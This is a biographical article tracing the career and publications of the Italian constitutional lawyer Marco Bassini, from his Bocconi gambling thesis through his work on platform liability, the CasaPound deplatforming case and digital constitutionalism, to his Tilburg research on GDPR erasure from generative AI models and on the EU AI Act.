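# Marco Bassini: a legal career from Bocconi University to Tilburg

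## Legal training, doctorate and first publications, 2010 to 2016

Marco Bassini is an Italian constitutional lawyer who works on freedom of expression, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Since February 2023 he has been Assistant Professor of Fundamental Rights and Artificial Intelligence at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where he belongs to the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT).

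Constitutional lawyers study the limits on public power and the fundamental rights that individuals have under a constitution, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights or the European Convention on Human Rights. The internet makes their work harder in two ways. Something posted in one country reaches readers in all the others, but each country balances free speech differently against interests such as reputation and public order. Private companies also run most of the sites where people now speak, while the drafters of most constitutions had only the state in mind.

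Much of the field concerns who is liable for unlawful content. A newspaper is a content provider. Its editors choose what to print, and they and the publisher can be liable if an article defames someone. An intermediary service, such as a host or a search engine, transmits, stores or helps people find what others have supplied. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempted carriers and hosts from liability for such material, provided that hosts acted quickly once they knew of something unlawful. The reasoning is that nobody at a host reads uploads before they appear, so nobody there has made the choice to publish for which the law holds an editor responsible. Another concern is that a host that risked damages for every upload would delete anything doubtful, much of it lawful speech.

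In 2014 Bassini published a note on *Google Spain*, a judgment the EU's Court of Justice had given that year. By then he had been working on internet law for about four years. In 2009 Mario Costeja González, a Barcelona resident, had complained that a Google search for his name brought up a 1998 newspaper item about the sale of his property to pay debts. According to the media law blog Inforrm (2016), the Spanish court would not let him proceed against the newspaper, *La Vanguardia*, and asked the Court of Justice what Google had to do about the link. The Court ruled that he could ask Google to remove it under certain conditions. The duty fell on Google, and the newspaper kept its page, because the claim rested on data protection rather than liability for speech.

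### The gambling thesis and the first joint paper

Bassini spent the spring semester of 2010 as a visiting student at the University of Richmond School of Law in Virginia, and that October he received his law degree from Bocconi University in Milan with full marks and honours. According to his 2019 CV, his thesis was on the regulation of online gambling. His adviser was Oreste Pollicino, professor of comparative public law and internet law at Bocconi, who became his most frequent co-author. In *The Protection of Fundamental Rights in Internet and Judicial Dialogue*, Pollicino wrote that he aimed to free internet law from the technicians and intellectual property lawyers who dominated it, and to give it a European and constitutional "soul".

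Gambling suited that programme well. The thesis examined the conflict between national gambling rules and the EU's free-movement principles, under which a company established in one member state may offer its services in the others. States restrict gambling through licences and monopolies, for reasons of morality, public order and revenue. Online, a bookmaker with a British licence can take bets from Italians without opening a shop in Italy. The E-Commerce Directive excluded gambling, so the Court of Justice had no common European rule to apply and had to decide case by case.

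*Internet Law in the Era of Transnational Law* (Pollicino and Bassini, 2011), a working paper that came out in April, six months after the degree, shows how Bassini saw the conflict. According to its first footnote, Pollicino wrote the introduction, the theory and the conclusions, and Bassini wrote the two long sections on case law. On gambling, Bassini starts from *Gambelli* (2003), in which Italian prosecutors had charged agents who collected bets for a British bookmaker without an Italian licence. The Court of Justice accepted that a state may restrict betting to protect consumers or public order, but only if it does so consistently. A state that encourages its citizens to bet for the benefit of the treasury cannot justify restrictions by the need to reduce betting. Bassini calls this the "hypocrisy test". In *Placanica* (2007), the Court went further and found that Italy's blanket exclusion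 of certain operators exceeded what was needed to fight crime.

The case law then shifted back in favour of national restrictions. In *Liga Portuguesa* (2009) the Court upheld a Portuguese gambling monopoly against Bwin, a bookmaker from Gibraltar, partly because online betting carries greater risks for consumers, and two rulings of June 2010 on the Dutch gambling rules took the same approach. Bassini reads the Italian restrictions as essentially protectionist. He also accepts that, without harmonisation, each state may choose its own level of protection, so a rule can be lawful in Portugal even if other states manage with milder ones.

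More broadly, the paper disputes a 1990s idea that the internet lies beyond the reach of national law. The American scholars David Johnson and David Post had written in 1996 that events online occur "everywhere but nowhere in particular", so no state has a better claim than any other to govern them. Pollicino answers that they relied on a notion of sovereignty that was outdated before the internet arrived, since states had long had to share control over broadcasting, finance and pollution. He adds that technology later made national regulation easier, because once websites could detect a visitor's location, states could demand that they treat visitors differently by country. Finally, a state's power to make rules for foreign content is separate from its power to enforce them, and only enforcement requires the defendant or some of the defendant's property to be within reach.

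For evidence, Bassini traces how American courts extended older tests to websites. Since 1945, a court in a US state has been able to hear a case against an outside defendant only if the defendant has "minimum contacts" with that state. In *Zippo* (1997), a federal court in Pennsylvania turned this into a sliding scale. A site's owner is subject to the court's jurisdiction if they knowingly do business with the state's residents through the site, but merely displaying information is not enough. In between, jurisdiction depends on how interactive and commercial the site is. Other courts looked at where the harm occurred. The High Court of Australia held in *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002) that an online article damages a reputation in the place where a reader downloads it.

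Bassini points out that if courts may hear a case wherever harm occurs, a publisher must either obey the strictest law anywhere or block readers country by country. A court that rules against a foreign website may also be unable to enforce its judgment. His main example is the *Yahoo!* litigation. Two French anti-racist organisations sued the company over auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French criminal law forbids. In May 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo! to make the auctions inaccessible from France, and it confirmed the order in November, although the company objected that this was technically impossible. At Yahoo!'s request, a federal court in California then held that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee of the US Constitution, barred enforcement of the order. An appeal panel reversed that decision in 2004 because the French organisations had done nothing to subject themselves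 to the jurisdiction of a Californian court.

Pollicino and Bassini do not quite agree on the remedy. Pollicino concludes that harmonisation from above is the least suitable method, since states will not hand over matters so close to their national identity. He prefers mutual recognition, in which each state accepts that another may protect the same value differently. Bassini takes the same view at the end of his pages on *Yahoo!*. Yet he ends the gambling pages by remarking that "only harmonisation of substantial rules seems to be a sound remedy", and then doubts whether states could ever agree on what public order means. The gambling cases he describes fit Pollicino's view better, because the Court of Justice had let each state keep its own standard and checked only whether the state applied it consistently.

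In the conclusions, Pollicino also proposes that people should be able to assert fundamental rights online against powerful private companies as well as the state. This proposal matters for Bassini's later work.

### Milan, two German institutes and Verona

Bassini did his legal traineeship in Milan between October 2010 and December 2012. His 2022 CV lists three firms, Baker & McKenzie, DCS & Partner and Portolano Cavallo, and gives the areas as technology and media, intellectual property and dispute resolution. He made two research visits to Germany in 2012. In February and March he was at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg, comparing how criminal law protects trade secrets. In July and August he was at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg, researching how digital technology affects the protection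 of fundamental rights. He passed the bar examination on 4 October 2013 and joined the Milan bar that December.

Bassini continued with his Heidelberg subject in his doctorate. He came first in the entrance examination for the University of Verona's programme in Italian and European constitutional law, started in January 2013 and defended his dissertation on 9 May 2016. Its title translates as "The Statute of Fundamental Rights on the Internet", where "statute" has the Italian legal sense of the whole body of rules that governs something. So he was examining which rules govern these rights when people exercise them online, in Italy and in other legal systems. Jean Monnet Program's *Marco Bassini*, a profile from his later stay in New York, describes the subject similarly, as the constitutional protection of fundamental rights on the internet in a comparative perspective.

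His publications from the Verona years address parts of that question. In 2014 he wrote on whether the criminal law of the press extends to the internet, and on the constitutional problems of a regulation under which Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, enforces copyright online. In 2015 he asked whether the courts were moving internet service providers towards a "complex" model of liability that went beyond the simple exemption of 2000. He also published an essay that year whose title translates as "Technologies advance, rules pass, but constitutions remain". The title probably reflects his instinct at the time to look for answers in existing constitutional guarantees before calling for new ones.

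In March 2015 Bassini spoke at a hearing of the Chamber of Deputies committee that was preparing a Declaration of Internet Rights. That year he and Pollicino also edited a book on the idea of an internet bill of rights. After the committee published the Declaration in the summer, the two expressed reservations about its treatment of the right to be forgotten and anonymous speech in *An Internet Bill of Rights?* (2015), a piece for the LSE Media Policy Project. The blog Inforrm also published the piece (Pollicino and Bassini, 2015), and described Pollicino in its introduction as counsel at Portolano Cavallo, one of the firms where Bassini had trained.

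Bassini's dissertation won Rotary's ETIC prize for the best doctoral thesis on information law of 2016. In 2018 it was also joint winner of the Vittorio Frosini Prize for information technology law, awarded by the Calamandrei Foundation and the journal *Il diritto dell'informazione e dell'informatica*.

### The Court of Justice and digital privacy

While Bassini was writing his dissertation, he and Pollicino also followed the Court of Justice's growing protection of personal data. *Reconciling right to be forgotten and freedom of information* is the published text of their lecture for a London workshop in June 2013, almost a year before *Google Spain*. A journal article under a similar title followed in 2014. The right, as they understood it, gives people a claim to an accurate picture of who they are now, if necessary through the erasure of old digital traces. This limits freedom of information,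 so they sought to reconcile the two. In *The Luxembourg sense of the internet* (2015), they asked whether the Court's rulings were adding up to a right to digital privacy.

Pollicino and Bassini directed their sharpest criticism at the *Schrems* judgment of October 2015. Max Schrems, an Austrian, had objected to the transfer of his Facebook data to the United States. Such transfers relied on Safe Harbour, a scheme under which American companies signed up to a set of privacy principles. The European Commission had approved the scheme in 2000, and the Court of Justice struck down that approval. In *Bridge is down, data truck can't get through*, Pollicino and Bassini (2017) find "some degree of manipulation" in how the Court reached its decision. The phrase is milder than it sounds, because Italian constitutional lawyers call a ruling "manipulative" when a court adds to a legal text or rewrites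 it while presenting the change as interpretation.

They had already set out the steps in Italian, in a chapter for Zeno-Zencovich and Resta's collection *La protezione transnazionale dei dati personali* (2016). The Data Protection Directive of 1995 allowed transfers to countries with an "adequate" level of protection. The Court took "adequate" to mean essentially equivalent to the protection within the EU, a much stricter standard, which American law failed to meet. In their view, the Charter made this reading possible. The judges began from the premise that they must read the directive in light of the Charter, although the directive is older and dates from a time when hardly anyone thought of fundamental rights as the EU's concern.

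Pollicino and Bassini see the same stretching in the Court's treatment of national data protection authorities. The Court held that an authority may examine a complaint about transfers to a country even after the Commission has found that country's protection adequate, but also that a Commission decision binds every organ of the member states until the Court annuls it. They consider this at least an apparent contradiction, which the Court dealt with by letting the authorities investigate while keeping the power to annul for itself. They also give some credit to commentators who saw the ruling as partly an emotional reaction to the revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and they suspect that the Commission's reasons in 2000 were not purely legal either.

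Part of this criticism has a good answer. The Charter has had the same rank as the EU treaties since 2009, and a court that reads an older directive in line with higher law is doing its job. Pollicino and Bassini concede that the directive already aimed at a high level of protection. Their criticism is stronger where the judges replaced the legislature's word, "adequate", with the stricter "equivalent".

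Bassini pursued this concern at New York University, where he was an Emile Noël Fellow at the Jean Monnet Center in the autumn of 2016. The Jean Monnet Program published an outline of his project, "Balancing Fundamental Rights on the Internet. Courts as Playmakers?" He argued that courts had taken over the protection of rights online because legislatures had been slow. In his view, courts in different legal orders weigh free expression, copyright and data protection differently, and their judgments have effects abroad. *Google Spain* and *Schrems* formally bind only the EU's member states, but they also affected American companies and the United States. He left open whether such judicial activism benefits constitutional law or requires lawyers to rethink some of their settled categories. On 29 September he presented the work to the other fellows, using the Court of Justice's data protection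 rulings as his case study.

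## Teaching, journals and research on online platforms, 2017 to 2022

Bassini returned to Bocconi after New York as a postdoctoral researcher in constitutional law, a post he held from May 2017 to April 2021. His CV of March 2022 describes his project as a search for the core of free expression as it passes "from the world of atoms to that of bits". In September 2021 he became adjunct professor of constitutional law, teaching courses under contract.

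Much of his teaching concerned technology. From 2017 he taught information technology law to students of economics and computer science. From 2018 he also taught a course on free speech and human rights online in the LL.M. in Law of Internet Technology, a master's programme for law graduates. He became coordinator of the LL.M. in January 2020. His MediaLaws profile gives 2022 as the year he left that role, while a profile at Bocconi's Baffi centre gives 2023. The difference may only reflect how each profile dates the academic year, since he left for Tilburg in February 2023, halfway through one.

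On 31 May 2021 Bassini obtained Italy's national scientific qualification for associate professor of constitutional law by a unanimous vote. A national committee of professors in each field judges candidates, mainly on their publications. Those who pass may compete for associate professorships at Italian universities.

His first Italian post above adjunct level was at Tuscia University in Viterbo, north of Rome. According to his MediaLaws profile, he was assistant professor of comparative law there before he joined Tilburg. He also taught a 54-hour course at Tuscia on comparative legal systems in the autumns of 2020 and 2021. The CV he signed on 9 March 2022 lists the course but not the professorship, which therefore most likely began after that date and lasted less than a year.

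### Who decides what stays online

In 2019 Bassini published *Internet e libertà di espressione*, a monograph that narrows the subject of his dissertation to a single right. He asks whether constitutions that predate the internet can still protect free expression on it. In *Le sfide alla libertà di espressione online*, a review of the book, Tresca (2021) explains that Bassini compares the United States with Europe throughout and gives Italy its own chapter. Bassini admits to an "implicit methodological asymmetry" because the two legal systems are hard to equate, but he could not leave out the United States, where the internet and its largest companies originated.

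His answer is largely yes. He concludes that Article 21 of the Italian Constitution "holds up, despite the passage of time". The article, which dates from 1948, protects expression in speech, in writing and by "every other means of dissemination", so a new medium does not obviously need a new text. Bassini also argues that states have managed to govern the technology, at first mostly through their courts and later through legislation, and that law should guide technology rather than the reverse.

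Bassini calls the relationship between citizen and state "trilateral" because platforms are now a party to it. He attributes a "dual nature" to platforms: they are private companies that seek profit, but they also perform a public function because their decisions affect what users can say. Tresca objects that this idea calls for a more precise account of how far public law categories can extend to private companies, especially powerful multinationals. She is right that it leaves a gap, since a judge could accept that Facebook has a dual nature and still not know which rules to apply to it.

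The book's last chapter takes privacy and copyright as case studies of rights that conflict with free expression. Bassini finds that in Europe free expression has often ranked below them, and that companies increasingly decide how to balance the rights. Since *Google Spain*, for example, Google's staff have had to weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding a page. He calls this the privatisation of enforcement and warns that it could become "private censorship". Tresca adds the October 2019 ruling in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, in which the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove comments identical to one already found unlawful and, under certain conditions, equivalent ones.

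In *Fundamental rights and private enforcement in the digital age*, an article for the *European Law Journal*, Bassini (2019) argues against changing the basis of internet service providers' liability, even though they now weigh rights against each other and so may seem more than mere intermediaries. Above all, he would keep the rule that they have no general duty to monitor content. He also wants regulators to reduce the pressure on providers, because the threat of liability, together with the power to decide, gives them an incentive to delete lawful material.

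Italian courts, moving the other way, had developed the notion of an "active" provider, a host that loses its exemption because it does more than store users' content, for instance by selecting or organising it. Bassini disliked this. His 2019 note on the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, had a title that translates as "The Court of Cassation and the simulacrum of the active provider", followed by a Latin tag about bad times. He called the Italian approach to liability "perilous" in the title of a chapter published the following year.

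The incentive argument is persuasive for content that might be illegal. It is much weaker when a platform removes a lawful post under its own terms of service, because the company is usually protecting its business or reputation and would do so even with lower liability. Bassini allows for this problem in his book, since he thinks some public intervention is necessary to keep the protection of freedoms from weakening. He addressed the problem directly after several well-known account suspensions.

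### CasaPound's Facebook page

On 9 September 2019 Facebook closed the page of CasaPound Italia, an Italian neo-fascist movement, along with the accounts of some members and sympathisers. The page had some 240,000 followers, according to Arena's *Rome Commercial Court enjoins Facebook to reactivate CasaPound Italia's account* (2020). Facebook cited its policy against incitement to hatred and violence. CasaPound said it had never promoted hate speech on the site, and Euronews (2019) noted that Facebook had displayed paid political advertisements from CasaPound pages as recently as the European elections that May.

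In December a judge in Rome ordered Facebook to restore the page while the case continued. She reasoned that a party absent from Facebook is in effect shut out of Italian political debate, or severely limited in it, and that the Constitution protects the plurality of parties. She concluded that Facebook held a "special position" and had to respect constitutional principles in its dealings with users. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2020), she also reasoned that it was not for Facebook to decide whether CasaPound was a legitimate political actor, when the Italian authorities had not outlawed it in more than ten years.

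The judge was treating Facebook much as American law treats a public forum, such as a street or park, where the government may not exclude speakers for their views. A private company can close a page for breaching its terms, even if every post on it is legal. If Facebook is a public forum, it can remove only what the law forbids, and CasaPound keeps its page until someone proves that its posts were unlawful. Every other user would have the same claim, including those who spread lawful falsehoods or insults that are not crimes.

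Giulio Enea Vigevani, a constitutional lawyer who has written with Bassini on fake news and media law, discusses the order in *Dal "caso Casapound" del 2019 alla "sentenza Casapound" del 2022* (2023). He finds it attractive as an ideal but weak as law. He grants that the Italian Constitution lets even the enemies of freedom take part in public debate, and that the order's approach would check the growing tendency to have large companies remove speech that is merely distasteful. But he argues that the judge inferred from Facebook's importance a duty to host any idea that is not illegal, which no statute imposes. The public broadcaster RAI has duties of pluralism because the law gives it a public service to perform, and Facebook has no such task. Vigevani also relies on the Constitutional Court's view that everyone's right to speak "by every means" requires the law only to make access to those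 means legally possible, not to put every means at everyone's disposal.

Other Italian judges mostly did not follow the CasaPound order. The Counter Extremism Project reports that in February 2020 another section of the same Rome court upheld the removal of accounts linked to Forza Nuova, a similar movement, ruling that freedom of expression does not protect hate speech. In August 2022 a judge in Varese accepted that users' constitutional rights can limit a platform's contractual freedom, but still let Facebook remove a video of an anti-vaccine speech in parliament because the restriction served public health. In December 2022, after a full trial, the Rome court revoked the CasaPound order.

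In *Social networks as new public forums?*, Bassini (2022) compares Italian and American cases on such "deplatforming". He examines whether the law should regulate social networks' moderation more strictly by treating them as public forums or as state actors, which are private bodies that American courts hold to the state's constitutional duties. He calls for more thorough consideration of these companies' role. Before the article appeared in *The Italian Review of International and Comparative Law*, he had spoken on the subject to several audiences, including in a March 2022 lecture in Milan whose title translates as "A right to post?".

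Bassini's position is clearer in *The Thin Line Between Countering Online Disinformation and Restricting Free Speech* (2024), a commentary for a Bocconi policy institute. The American debate has been heavily influenced by *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court described cyberspace as the modern public square. Bassini thinks others mistook this metaphor for a rule. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a social network may suppress speech that the state could not restrict. He accepts that this makes sense as existing law but doubts whether it will remain adequate now that so much public debate takes place on these sites.

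Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited moderation, including a ban on removing candidates for office. Bassini describes how federal courts then disagreed over whether platforms have their own free-speech right to moderate. He seems more comfortable with the EU's Digital Services Act, which leaves platforms private but requires them to take due account of users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. He adds that this does not by itself let users enforce freedom of expression directly against a social network.

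The CasaPound case gives this middle course some support. According to Vigevani, Facebook closed the page without giving notice or reasons. A duty to provide both would have dealt with the most obvious unfairness without forcing Facebook to carry every lawful post. But it would not have resolved the judge's larger worry, because a party that loses its page after a properly reasoned decision is still at a disadvantage in the next election.

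### De Gregorio and digital constitutionalism

Bassini's other regular co-author in these years was Giovanni De Gregorio, who earned his law degree at Bocconi in 2017 and his doctorate at Milano-Bicocca in 2021. He then moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher and later to the Católica law school in Lisbon, where he holds a chair in law and technology. According to his profile on Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese database of researchers, his doctorate was on European digital constitutionalism, which he regards as a reaction to the dominance of the rules private companies set online.

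Digital constitutionalism is the study of how constitutional rights and limits on power apply to digital technology, including to private companies. In the introduction to *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2022), De Gregorio argues that threats to individual rights now come from private decisions as well as public interference. He does not expect the market to correct this on its own, and wants constitutional lawyers to rethink their subject as a framework of values for a society increasingly shaped by algorithms. Pollicino had proposed something similar in a 2011 paper with Bassini.

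Some Italian constitutional lawyers reject the term "digital constitutionalism". Bucalo, in *La libertà di espressione in rete fra content moderation dei social network*, cites one who calls it a gamble of doubtful use and prefers a "constitutionalism without adjectives", which would rely on its established categories to bring power under citizens' control. Vigevani (2025) writes of the "myth" of digital constitutionalism in a section heading. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, since the critics also want to restrain power. But the two sides also disagree about whether the established categories are enough, and on that question Bassini stands between them. The critics would welcome his conclusion about Article 21, but the "trilateral" relationship he describes is also De Gregorio's subject.

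Pollicino, De Gregorio and Bassini wrote a textbook, *Internet Law and Protection of Fundamental Rights* (2023), which covers the field in thirteen chapters and 200 pages. It begins with regulation, jurisdiction and access to the internet, then turns to content, including free speech, provider liability, disinformation, copyright and audiovisual services. The last part covers privacy and data, including the right to be forgotten and data transfers abroad. Most of these subjects also appear in Bassini's earlier work.

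He also began to write about artificial intelligence. In 2018 he, Pollicino and Laura Liguori wrote a chapter on responsibility and accountability for AI systems for a collection edited by Franco Pizzetti. The chapter's title asks whether the law is heading towards new paradigms. From February to November 2019 he sat on a panel of lawyers that the Leonardo foundation, an Italian cultural body, set up to draft an ethical and legal statute for AI. Alessandro Pajno chaired the panel. That year Pajno, Bassini, De Gregorio, Pollicino and five others published a survey of the legal problems of AI in the *BioLaw Journal*. In November 2020 Bassini spoke at a conference in Trento on whether court procedure needs an "algorithmic" version of each party's right to answer the other side's case.

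Bassini also researched populism. In a 2018 working paper, he used the Five Star Movement, an Italian party that grew up around the internet, as his case study. He later reworked the paper for a journal and then for a book.

### Editorial work

Bassini has helped edit MediaLaws, a website on media and technology law, since December 2010. Its journal, *Rivista di diritto dei media*, published several of his pieces on platforms and, later, Vigevani's essay on CasaPound. He has also worked for many other publications. The table lists the roles in his 2022 CV, with later ones from MediaLaws and the Rivista di diritti comparati (2026). If a role has only a starting date, he still held it in March 2022.

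| Role | Usual work | Publications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deputy editor | Helps the editor-in-chief decide what to publish | *Rivista di diritto dei media* (from September 2018); MediaLaws (current) |
| Editorial coordinator | Runs the staff who handle submissions | MediaLaws (from December 2010); the "Law and Media" working papers (from February 2016); *Rivista di diritto dei media* (from July 2017); *Rivista di diritti comparati* (jointly, in 2026) |
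| Head of editorial committee | Oversees the choice of books | Verba Libera 4.0, a book series (from June 2016) |
| Associate editor | Assesses articles and guides them through review | *The Italian Law Journal* (from January 2017) |
| Member of editorial staff or committee | Checks submissions and prepares articles for publication | *Diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo* (from January 2013); *DIMT* (from January 2016); *Osservatorio Costituzionale*, foreign law section (2016 to 2018); *Rivista di diritti comparati* (from March 2017); *Rivista di Diritto delle Arti e dello Spettacolo* (from June 2017); *Diritto costituzionale* (from January 2021) |
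| Member of scientific committee | Advises on direction and standards | *Ius in Itinere* (from September 2018) |
| Expert reviewer | Judges individual manuscripts | *Rivista italiana di informatica e diritto* (from January 2019) |
| Student editor | Edits working papers | Bocconi School of Law Student-Edited Papers (2008 to 2010) |

Four of the journals he helped edit in 2022 belong to "class A", the top category in Italy's official rating. Committees give weight to articles in class A journals when they decide on the national qualification, so publishing in them matters to younger scholars.

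### Work for public bodies

Italy's innovation ministry set up a group of experts on pandemic data by a decree of 31 March 2020, and Bassini served until June in its subgroup on the law of data management during the emergency. In 2021 he, Pollicino and De Gregorio contributed three chapters to a collection on the pandemic and democracy, including one on the power of surveillance and the right to privacy.

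In July 2020 Bassini began representing MediaLaws at the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is the human rights organisation behind the European Convention, and is separate from the EU. The committee was studying whether states should agree on a legal framework for AI. MediaLaws had observer status, so Bassini could join the discussions but not vote. He belonged to the subgroups on policy development and on consultation.

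He also gave evidence to the Italian Senate three times. On 6 October 2020 he addressed the constitutional affairs committee about a bill to create a parliamentary inquiry into the mass spread of false information. On 5 October 2021 he spoke to the special committee on intolerance, racism and antisemitism, which was investigating hate speech and recent European rules on it. Four weeks later he returned to the constitutional affairs committee to discuss an emergency decree that combined rules on access to cultural and sporting events with changes to data protection.

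From April 2022 to April 2023, Bassini was an external legal adviser to AGCOM, the communications authority whose copyright regulation he had written about in 2014. This work continued for about two months after he took up his post in Tilburg. He has also been an external legal adviser to the innovation ministry.

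## The move to Tilburg and the work done there since 2023

In February 2023, Bassini took up a post at Tilburg University with both fundamental rights and AI in its title, and the university still lists him under that title as of December 2026. TILT, part of Tilburg Law School, studies how law deals with new technology. According to the University of Fribourg's profile, *Prof. Dr. Marco Bassini*, he teaches Regulation and Governance of AI in the Law and Technology master's programme, and Law, Technology, and Society to undergraduates in Global Law.

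He kept his ties to Bocconi, becoming a fellow of its Baffi Centre on Economics, Finance and Regulation in September 2023. Since October 2023 he has lectured at Bocconi and at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, where he teaches a course on data privacy. Tilburg University records that in November 2025 he gave expert comment for a news story on gambling promotions on YouTube, a subject close to his first thesis. He has also advised on data protection at law firms in Milan and Rome and served as data protection officer for an Italian company. That experience may help explain why he considers what companies can feasibly do more in his Tilburg work than in his earlier writing.

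### RetrAIn and the right to erasure

Bassini is principal investigator of RetrAIn, a project on enforcing constitutional rights against generative AI. A starter grant from the Dutch government funds the project, which runs from July 2024 to June 2027. Its researcher is Giovana Figueiredo Peluso Lopes, who studied law in Brazil and received her doctorate from KU Leuven in October 2024 for a thesis on whether there is a duty to enhance judges' cognition. According to Tilburg University, she also works on CONSENTIS, a project on managing identity and consent in EU data policy.

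*Generative AI and fundamental rights enforcement* (2024), a talk at the University of Perugia ten weeks into the project, was about whether there is "a right to make AI forget illegal output". Suppose a chatbot tells people that an accountant in Milan has a conviction for fraud. The false claim comes from a web page that the developer copied for training. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, the accountant can have her personal data erased in certain circumstances. The developer can delete its copy of the web page, but training has already used that page to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. No single weight contains the claim, so the developer can't delete it like a row in a database, and the chatbot may go on repeating it.

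The developer might reply that the model contains only statistical relationships, not personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued something similar in 2024. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected the argument as a general rule. In the Board's opinion, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by prompting it. A chatbot that names the accountant would fail the second condition.

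It is less clear what erasure then requires. Bassini and Cristiana Firullo, a Cornell doctoral candidate who works on the economics of digital platforms, go through the options in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the think tank CERRE. Retraining a leading model without the page could cost millions of dollars in computing, and the new model might still produce the claim from other material. "Machine unlearning" techniques try to remove the page's influence from the existing model, but it is hard to verify that they have succeeded. Filtering the output is much cheaper and keeps the claim from most users, but the data stays in the model and a determined attacker may still be able to extract it.

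Bassini and Firullo conclude that retraining should be a last resort and that developers should mainly limit the personal data that enters a model. They also see a precedent in *Google Spain*, where removing a link was enough, and courts could accept a filter on the same reasoning.

The comparison has limits. The newspaper item about Costeja González was lawful, and some readers might have had good reason to look for it, but nobody has a legitimate interest in an invented conviction. Google also only had to remove certain addresses from its results, whereas a filter must recognise the claim in any wording. Greater care before training does not help a person whose data is already in a model.

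G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, is more pessimistic and finds the GDPR's rules on accuracy and erasure difficult, if not impossible, to apply to generative AI. Bassini and Firullo think the right to erasure still applies, but they expect it to increasingly constrain how developers design models. That might protect the public fairly well, but it gives the accountant less protection than she seems to have under the GDPR.

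RetrAIn's publications have so far covered erasure in less detail than the think-tank report did. Figueiredo Peluso Lopes presented the project at a TILT symposium (*RetrAIn*, 2025), and in 2026 she and Bassini published a two-page conference abstract, "Forget Me Not". Much of their other joint work concerns AI-generated speech.

The project also funded *Special Issue VIII/2026* of the *Rivista di diritti comparati*, which Bassini edited with Lopes's assistance. In his introduction, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. Connecting the Dots* (2026), he writes that AI is no longer merely something for the law to regulate, because it now shapes the environment in which people exercise their rights. He worries that the law on the subject is fragmented, and the six articles give some examples:

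- Lopes and Pratiksha Ashok examine automated content moderation, which platforms need because of the volume of posts but which also removes lawful ones. They point out that this harms readers as well as authors, since freedom of expression includes the right to receive information.
- Thomas Margoni and Leona King consider AI companies that invoke trade secrets against the AI Act's transparency duties. They would have an independent authority review such claims.
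- Federica Paolucci, of Bocconi's Baffi Centre, uses *Glukhin v. Russia*, a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, to show how facial recognition can deter people from taking part in protests.
- Costanza Nardocci discusses "proxy discrimination", in which a system relies on a factor that predicts membership of a protected group. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, for instance, and the law's division between direct and indirect discrimination does not fit such cases well.

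Aimen Taimur writes on technologies that infer or manipulate mental states, and Gloria González Fuster on data protection.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits a few uses and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and are built into other companies' products. Suppliers of these models must document them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

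The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, details how to fulfil them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting. It invited companies, academics, civil society groups and other interested parties to apply, and about a thousand participants joined. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and the others commented on them. The University of Fribourg describes Bassini as one of the experts whom the AI Office selected. He was not among the thirteen, so he was most likely one of the participants who could comment. The Fribourg profile does not specify what he proposed, so it gives no basis for crediting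 him with any particular part of the Code.

His general view of the Act is better documented. In *Regulate to Compete?*, an essay from April 2025, he writes that the EU's problem is how to regulate, not whether to. He notes that the Act covers a company outside Europe if that company offers an AI system in the EU, or if people in the EU use the system's output. It also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to respect EU copyright reservations, even if they train the models entirely outside the EU, where the copyright directive would not normally apply.

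Bassini worries most that companies will treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise because their duties are unclear. His example is the assessment of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. The Act does not specify which rights to examine, so the assessment covers the whole EU Charter, and few businesses have expertise in human rights. Many will also struggle to tell whether their system is high-risk. He adds that the Commission's guidelines do not always reduce the uncertainty, and that the Code, then in draft, might make compliance more burdensome.

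The essay's point about classification is fair. The rights assessment affects fewer businesses than the essay implies, because the duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. A shorter list of rights would be easier to apply but would leave some people's rights unexamined.

### CERRE and the quality of EU law-making

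Bassini wrote the essay for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a non-profit think tank in Brussels. He joined CERRE's network the following month and is now a research fellow there. Regulators, universities and companies in the sectors CERRE studies support its work as members. Each report names the members that gave it "support and/or input", which for the 2026 report were Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Irish media regulator. CERRE promises its authors academic independence, and the reports state that the views are the authors' own. Still, several of these companies have a large financial interest in how the EU regulates data.

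Bassini's first CERRE report, *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, written with Mariateresa Maggiolino and Alexandre de Streel, came out in January 2025. It examines the impact assessments for the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms' conduct towards competitors and business users. In an impact assessment, the Commission estimates a proposed law's effects before Parliament and the member states negotiate the text.

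Bassini and colleagues find that the Commission seriously underestimated what the GDPR would cost small and medium-sized companies. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more on a small company than on a large platform. In their view, the Commission wrote too little about economic effects in its assessment for the Digital Services Act, and was unclear about possible harm to innovation and security in the one for the Digital Markets Act. They want the Commission to explain how each rule is supposed to change companies' conduct and how that change would benefit users. They prefer orders of magnitude where exact figures would mislead.

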